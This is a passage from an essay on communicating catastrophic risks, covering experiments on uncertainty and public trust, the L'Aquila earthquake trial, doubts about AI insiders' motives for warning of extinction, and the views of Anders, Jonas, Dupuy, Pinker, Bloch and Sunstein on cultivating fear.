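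That seems too demanding. A mistake in a safety paper doesn't make black holes more dangerous. If the argument failed, readers would return to the probability they gave the disaster beforehand, which could reasonably be far below 0.15%. The safety case for the earlier collider at Brookhaven shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived cosmic rays. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could observe their own planet's destruction, so its survival was weaker evidence than it looked. After correcting for this, they put the upper limit on the risk at under one in a trillion a year, lower than an earlier limit of two in a billion.

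Ord and colleagues note that the formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies that AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. A listener who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, should estimate it at about 50%. Informed people disagree about whether the arguments about AI are sound, so a listener's estimate depends mainly on how much they trust the reasoning. A speaker can therefore help more by explaining the reasoning than by giving a more precise number.

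### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Many scientists expect the public to trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

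| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague words made a statistically significant difference. When the researchers combined four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = −0.15), but vague words reduced it much more (−0.55). The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, some readers of the BBC's website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others read that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, the two groups trusted the figure about equally. Calling a number "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers didn't seem to notice that the word expressed any doubt.

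Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. According to the Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source, while vague words lowered both. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

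Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for an unemployment figure, but not for a disputed forecast of extinction. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people react to this deeper, more subjective uncertainty. Extinction forecasts also span much wider ranges. Even within the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the highest was 48 times the lowest. The nearest test was van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment, which used a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Including the range did not detectably reduce trust in the number, but giving the range without the central estimate did.

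Reporting that experts disagree may do a little more harm. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that it made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12) but did not affect credibility. Including advice may help. In a Canadian study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people who read that experts disagreed about an invented microbe in tap water trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

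These effects are small enough that fear of losing trust is a poor reason to hide doubt. A speaker who puts the risk from AI at 10% could call this a personal judgement, add that other informed people's estimates run from well under 1% to over 50%, and explain the main reason for the difference. Gold and Shendruk would still object that the number sounds more scientific than it is. Price replies that people can't avoid contested probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Replacing the number with a word like "likely" doesn't solve the problem, because people understand such words very differently.

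### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Speakers who play down a risk can do at least as much harm as those who exaggerate it. From October 2008 a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. An amateur seismologist alarmed residents by predicting a large one from radon measurements, a method scientists consider unreliable.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent leading experts to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes court papers according to which he told a regional official by telephone that the meeting would be a "media move" to reassure people. He also said that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they released energy, so there would never be a big one. But an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases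 as much energy as about 2,800 of magnitude 4.

At the meeting the experts agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. But local and national media broadcast a television interview in which Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that there was no danger, that the release of energy was favourable, and that people should have a glass of wine. Imperiale and Vanclay write that he gave the interview before the meeting, while Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, place it afterwards.

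Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Two tremors had frightened the city a few hours earlier, and some residents went to sleep in their cars. Many others stayed at home, reassured by what officials had said.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The trial was about how they had assessed the risk and what the public had heard, but many scientists abroad were outraged because they believed the court had punished the men for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists, finding that their analysis was scientifically correct and that only the civil protection department was responsible for informing the public. It reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014), and cleared him over 16 deaths but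 not 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes a year later (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

Demichelis and Ongaro think the public heard "nobody can predict an earthquake" as "there will be no earthquake". The truth was harder to explain, because a series of tremors can make a large earthquake up to a thousand times more likely and still leave it improbable. If the chance in an ordinary week were 1 in 200,000, a thousandfold increase would raise it to 1 in 200. An official could have said that a disaster remained unlikely but was much more likely than usual, and that people in weak buildings might prefer to sleep elsewhere for a while.

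### What the speaker stands to gain

Bertolaso wanted to calm the public. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L’Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”*, argue that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks with few consequences for themselves. In 2026, critics suspected that people who warned about AI wanted to cause alarm. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) maintains that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks predictions of disaster impress investors.

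Jacob Coxon anticipated the charge in his resignation post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But people have given up far more for false beliefs, so it is not evidence that he was right.

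His sacrifice also doesn't answer every version of the criticism, because a sincere warning can still be good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says that warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and accepts that the danger may also be real.

A warning from someone who may profit from it is evidence of danger only if that person is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If insiders are four times as likely to raise the alarm when it is dangerous as when it isn't, hearing them should raise her estimate to about 31%. If they would raise it equally often either way, because alarm attracts investors, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if insiders are more likely to raise the alarm when the technology is harmless.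 Serazio comes close to suggesting this when he says that the industry's sales pitch has grown more frenzied as its finances have become more precarious, but he offers no evidence that weak products lead to more talk of extinction.

Suspicion of a speaker's motives can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it is rarely evidence against the danger. The same applies to reassurance. AI companies may gain from seeming powerful, but they also gain from seeming safe enough to leave unregulated, and parts of the industry have paid for campaigns against stricter rules. Ord and colleagues warn that people assessing a risk tend to find what they hope for, whether they support a technology or protest against it.

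A speaker's expertise needs checking too. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people building the technology must know best. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought that after about three years at the two companies Coxon could testify to what people there believed, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. An interviewer could ask speakers which of their claims come from experience and which are forecasts, and whether they own shares.

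### When is it fair to frighten people?

A speaker who is honest about the odds and has nothing to gain may still set out to frighten the audience, which some people would call manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. By this definition, a doctor who frightens a smoker about lung cancer isn't manipulating him if she thinks he ought to be afraid, but a salesman is manipulating a customer if he frightens her about burglars while thinking the street is safe.

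Noggle's definition rightly allows for fear that fits the danger, but it also lets fanatics use almost any trick if they sincerely think that everybody should be terrified. So it also matters whether the speaker hides something that would change the audience's mind.

A message can mislead people without containing a false statement. Suppose that a new technology raises the yearly chance of some catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million. "It doubles the risk" is true and alarming, but people who heard both figures might not worry. Demichelis and Ongaro point out that with very rare disasters, such wording may be more effective at changing behaviour because it hides how small the risk is. They suggest that the usual advice to make the underlying risk clear might therefore have to be reversed for such events. Reversing it would be unfair to the audience, because the message works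 only if people don't know the original risk.

A speaker can fairly quote a risk over a lifetime instead of a year, because a small yearly risk adds up, and giving both figures doesn't weaken the point. One test of a message is whether it would still work if the speaker explained the technique. A speaker could safely say, "I'm giving you the lifetime figure because you will be exposed to this for your whole life." The message would fail if the explanation were, "I'm saying the risk has doubled because I hope you won't ask what it was before."

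*The Day After* showed viewers people dying of radiation sickness, which a nuclear war would certainly cause. But if Sunstein is right that such vivid images make people neglect the odds, even an accurate film can leave viewers with a false idea of how likely a war is. A dry statement can also mislead, because "a hundred million dead" may stir little more feeling than "ten million dead". No description of a catastrophe is neutral, but a speaker can at least give the odds alongside the pictures and avoid implying that the worst case is the expected one. ABC did something similar when it followed the film with a debate in which the participants disagreed about nuclear policy.

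Campaigners may also be tempted to exaggerate the remedy's effect, since frightening messages work better when listeners are told that the recommended action will help. Telling each listener that their signature could save the world would exploit their fear, even if everything said about the danger were true. A campaigner could truthfully say that a million signatures might make a difference, though any single one almost certainly won't.

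## Should a society cultivate fear of its own end?

Some philosophers think people should cultivate a lasting fear that humanity could end, because without it they will not take the danger seriously. Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy each defended a version of this view. Opponents think such fear makes people passive, or reckless about every danger except the one they fear.

### The courage to be afraid

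Günther Anders was a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, written in 1957, he argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine. He wrote that at best we can repent the murder of one man and perhaps picture the murder of ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". Imagination and feeling may hold back a killer who faces his victim, but they restrain people less as the deed gets larger, and they do much less to hold back someone who releases a bomb.

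Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire (Dawsey 2026, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*). The gap closely resembles what Slovic later called psychic numbing.

Anders called the 1950s an age of inability to fear, although people often described the decade as an age of fear. He told readers to have "the courage to be afraid", to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserved, and to pass that fear on. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes a line he wrote elsewhere, "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself". The fear would have to be permanent, because even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build one.

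Anders partly blamed the division of labour. People assume that nuclear weapons are the business of politicians and generals, and because they aren't allowed to meddle in the problem, they soon feel they needn't worry about it. He answered that nobody is competent to handle the end of the world, so everyone has the same right and duty to warn of it.

He also blamed the belief in progress. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay published in English in 2019, he pointed out that Christians expected God's kingdom to follow the end of the world, and that believers in progress expected a better world without such an end. So hardly anybody had practice in thinking about an end with nothing after it. He also complained that people took each year without a nuclear war as proof that they could live safely with the bomb.

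That inference is only partly mistaken. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb would have been only about 2%. Those years are therefore good evidence against a risk that high, but weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1%.

A more serious problem is that Anders matched fear to the size of a danger and ignored its probability. Taken literally, his rule means we should dread a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as much as a one-in-ten chance. Matching fear to expected harm would fix this, but by his own account our feelings can't grow to that scale. His most useful point may be the more modest one that feeling calm about a danger is poor evidence that we are safe from it.

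Dawsey, who writes as a Marxist, objects that Anders traced the problem to human nature and so neglected the conflict between workers and the people who own the technology. Anders did write that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. To act, frightened people need to know who should do what, and that is harder to say if everybody is equally at fault for failing to imagine the danger.

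### What fear can teach

Hans Jonas had been a friend of Anders since their student days. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture of 1972, he wrote that fear "can do the job" when a danger is close enough to hit us, but fails when the danger is distant. He therefore proposed a new moral rule, that our actions must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He admitted that a person could break this rule without self-contradiction, by wanting a pleasant present and no future for humanity.

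In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas gave fear a larger role. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", a method of discovery that uses fear. In Franzini Tibaldeo's summary (*Heurystyka strachu*, 2015), we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake. Someone who has never thought about clean water may discover how much it matters when they hear that the reservoir is poisoned. Distant dangers don't frighten us unprompted, so Jonas thought we had a duty to imagine them and let ourselves be moved by what we imagined.

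Jonas also held that when everything is at stake, a prediction of disaster should count for more than a prediction of success. He argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas modern technology makes large changes that people may be unable to reverse. People may gamble with their own money, but not with the existence of humanity, which isn't theirs to lose. He allowed leaders to take desperate risks to save their people from ruin, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable.

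Suppose a new technology would save 100 million lives but carry a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people. The expected toll is 83 million, so someone who counts only expected deaths among people now alive would go ahead. Jonas would refuse however many lives the technology was expected to save.

*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) describes an alarming passage in Jonas's book, where he considers whether an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny, and even the "dangerous game of mass deception". Dinneen reads the passage as itself a use of fear, meant to frighten readers with the prospect of tyranny so that they change willingly before somebody forces them to. That is a generous reading. If it is wrong, Jonas was prepared to consider lying to people about a danger in the name of responsibility.

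### A prophecy that must not come true

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy begins from a story by Anders, retold in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of forecasting a flood that nobody believes in, so he dresses as a mourner. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

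Dupuy thinks that the main obstacle to preventing a catastrophe is disbelief rather than lack of knowledge. In August 1914 the philosopher Henri Bergson found that war had seemed to him both probable and impossible until the day it came. Dupuy concludes that a prophet has to make the catastrophe seem as real as something that has already happened. This leads to a paradox:

1. People who think a catastrophe is merely possible don't believe in it enough to act.
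2. The prophet therefore announces it as part of a fixed future.
3. If people believe him and prevent it, the prophecy was false.
4. If they believe that nothing can prevent it, they have no reason to act, and the prophecy was useless.

Ordinary warnings avoid this. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, gives the example of Bison Futé, the French traffic service. If it forecasts jams on Saturday and many drivers leave on Friday instead, the roads may be clear, but the service has made no mistake, because it was describing what would happen if nobody changed their plans. Dupuy accepts that such a warning involves no paradox, but he doubts that it makes a catastrophe feel real.

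Dupuy's solution, set out in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, is to look for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still comes true after people have heard it and reacted. French economic planners tried to do this by publishing a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and believable enough for them to help bring it about. A forecast of catastrophe can't work in the same way, because people who believed it would prevent the catastrophe. So Dupuy adds the words "barring an accident". He forecasts that people will avert the catastrophe, except for a very small probability, ε, that they fail. This probability must be above zero to give people something to fear, because their fear is what averts the catastrophe with probability 1 − ε.

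This removes the contradiction, but ordinary probabilities can remove it too. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point the experts announce leads people to reduce the real risk by one point. If the experts announce 10%, the risk falls to zero and they are wrong. If they announce 5%, it falls to 5% and they are right. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can be correct for the same reason, even though voters react to it. Dupuy insists that ε is not an ordinary probability, because in a fixed future the catastrophe and its absence are somehow both present, but the example works without that assumption.

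The psychological half of the paradox remains, because Dupuy wants ε to be vanishingly small for something like a nuclear war, and many people treat a tiny probability as zero. If the prophet leaves ε out, they hear that the catastrophe is certain. Dupuy himself attacks French "collapsologists" such as Yves Cochet, who wrote that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030. He thinks such claims discourage people from acting and so make a collapse more likely. He says his own catastrophe is "necessary" but not "certain", meaning that it is inevitable only in hindsight. A frightened public probably won't make that distinction.

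The lone prophet's method also raises a problem of honesty. Dupuy says it works better when the audience doesn't know it is taking part, so it would fail the test of whether a message still works once the speaker explains the technique. He prefers a democratic version, in which a society knowingly agrees to treat the catastrophe as its future. In *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), the philosopher Corry Shores objects that powerful people who profit from fossil fuels would have to agree, and that realising this could discourage everyone else. Dupuy concedes that his idea is not a blueprint for political action.

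Dupuy cites a researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is so, a speaker who wants people to believe in a danger should take the simpler approach of showing them a way to avoid it, rather than telling them that it is fated.

### The case against doom

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that cultivating such fear does harm. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Americans' fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which did not exist, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons helped to justify a war. He also thinks that people have a limited supply of worry and waste it on dangers he considers remote, including destruction by AI. Worst of all, people who think "humanity is screwed" will see no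 reason to make sacrifices.

Fear of an Iraqi bomb led governments to do too much, rather than too little, as fatalism does. Pinker can consistently hold that fear has both effects, on different people or at different times. But then he can't predict which effect it will have next, and his examples don't show that talk of doom generally leaves people passive. His evidence for that claim is Randle and Eckersley's survey, in which the people who expected the worst often wanted to look after their own but were as keen as anyone on transforming society.

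In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's* book, the philosopher Émile Torres replied that fear can also be "a great motivator". Torres found no data for another idea Pinker had borrowed, that fear of collapse is a major reason Americans aren't happier. The two also disagreed about a remark by the writer Eric Zencey, who said that apocalyptic thinking is seductive because it gives life historical meaning. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) explained that he had quoted Zencey to show that such fears are attractive, not that they are groundless. The difference matters because people can enjoy believing something that is true.

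Pinker's best point is that calling something a problem to solve directs attention to the solution. He still says that dealing with climate change and nuclear weapons will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". Anders would ask where that pressure would come from if nobody were afraid. Many people in the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and to save the ozone layer were frightened and also had a specific demand, so both Pinker and Anders could cite these campaigns as support.

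### Hope as a rival to fear

The German Marxist Ernst Bloch gave a deeper reason to prefer hope. Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, plays on Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*), from the 1950s. Bloch thought that fear is passive and closes people in, whereas hope directs them towards what does not yet exist but could. He said that hope, unlike cheerful confidence, can always be disappointed and has to be learned by studying what is really possible.

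If he is right, fear is a poor way to discover what matters, because we can learn from it that we want to survive but not what for. The experiment by Schubert and colleagues partly supports him, because far more people found extinction uniquely bad after reading that any survivors' descendants would enjoy a long and far better future. But the hopeful version also gave humanity more to lose, so its effect may not have come from hope alone.

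Jonas replied that people who expect utopia may accept almost any risk to reach it, and he thought the world as it is already had enough worth keeping. But he agreed that nobody acts without some hope of success, and said the fear he recommended was one that moves people to act. Both therefore wanted people to act, and they disagreed mainly about whether to aim for a better world or to preserve this one.

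Anders was less interested in hope than either of them. When asked about his despair, he replied that it was no concern of his, and that people should carry on as if they did not feel it.

### Every course has its dangers

Sunstein's objection is about how people make decisions. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything. It rules out any step that might cause serious harm, but doing nothing may also cause serious harm. A government that bans nuclear power because it fears a meltdown may end up burning more coal. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they focus on one danger and forget the others.

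Fear of one extinction risk can leave us exposed to another. Pinker points out that technology could let us push an asteroid off course. If people in 1950 had been so afraid of missiles that they had given up rockets, we would be safer from nuclear war but helpless against a large asteroid. Fear doesn't help us compare the two risks, because it draws attention to whichever is easier to picture.

Making the principle more exact has not solved the problem. Earlier proofs showed that certain precise versions conflict with other reasonable rules for making decisions, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to cases where nobody can put a probability on the outcomes. A conflict could arise, for example, if avoiding catastrophe always came first, because people would then have to give up every other good to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk.

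Jonas has a partial answer. His rule forbids staking everything to make life better, so it still settles the choice when only one course threatens humanity. In the example of the technology that would save 100 million lives, we should refuse under his rule. When both courses could end in extinction, the rule can't settle the choice, and we are back to comparing disputed probabilities. Sunstein also moved some way towards Jonas by accepting special precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability, as long as people also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

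### Which of these claims could anyone test?

Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity and Anders's view that everyone has a duty to warn are moral claims. No experiment could show whether it is right to accept a 1% chance of extinction to save 100 million lives, or whether humanity ought to continue at all. Sunstein's main objection is partly logical, because a rule that forbids every option gives no guidance, however people feel about it.

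Other claims are predictions about behaviour. Anders predicted that feelings would not keep up with the number of victims, and Slovic's work largely supports him. Dupuy says people don't believe in catastrophes they regard as merely possible. That is true of some people, but in the insurance experiments many others paid far more than the expected loss to escape a small risk. Surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic gave little support to Pinker's claim that people have a finite supply of worry. His claim about fatalism and Bloch's claim that fear is passive are about what causes people to act, so testing them requires experiments rather than surveys of people who are already afraid.

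Nobody has tested the effects of cultivating fear, which would take years. Researchers could randomly assign schools to teach about nuclear war in a frightening way, a hopeful way or a mixture of the two, then follow the pupils for a decade and record their political activity, career choices and mental health. If the frightened pupils became more miserable and no more active, Pinker would have a strong case for stopping the frightening lessons. Anders could still reply that some things deserve fear, much as a death deserves grief, whether or not the fear is useful.
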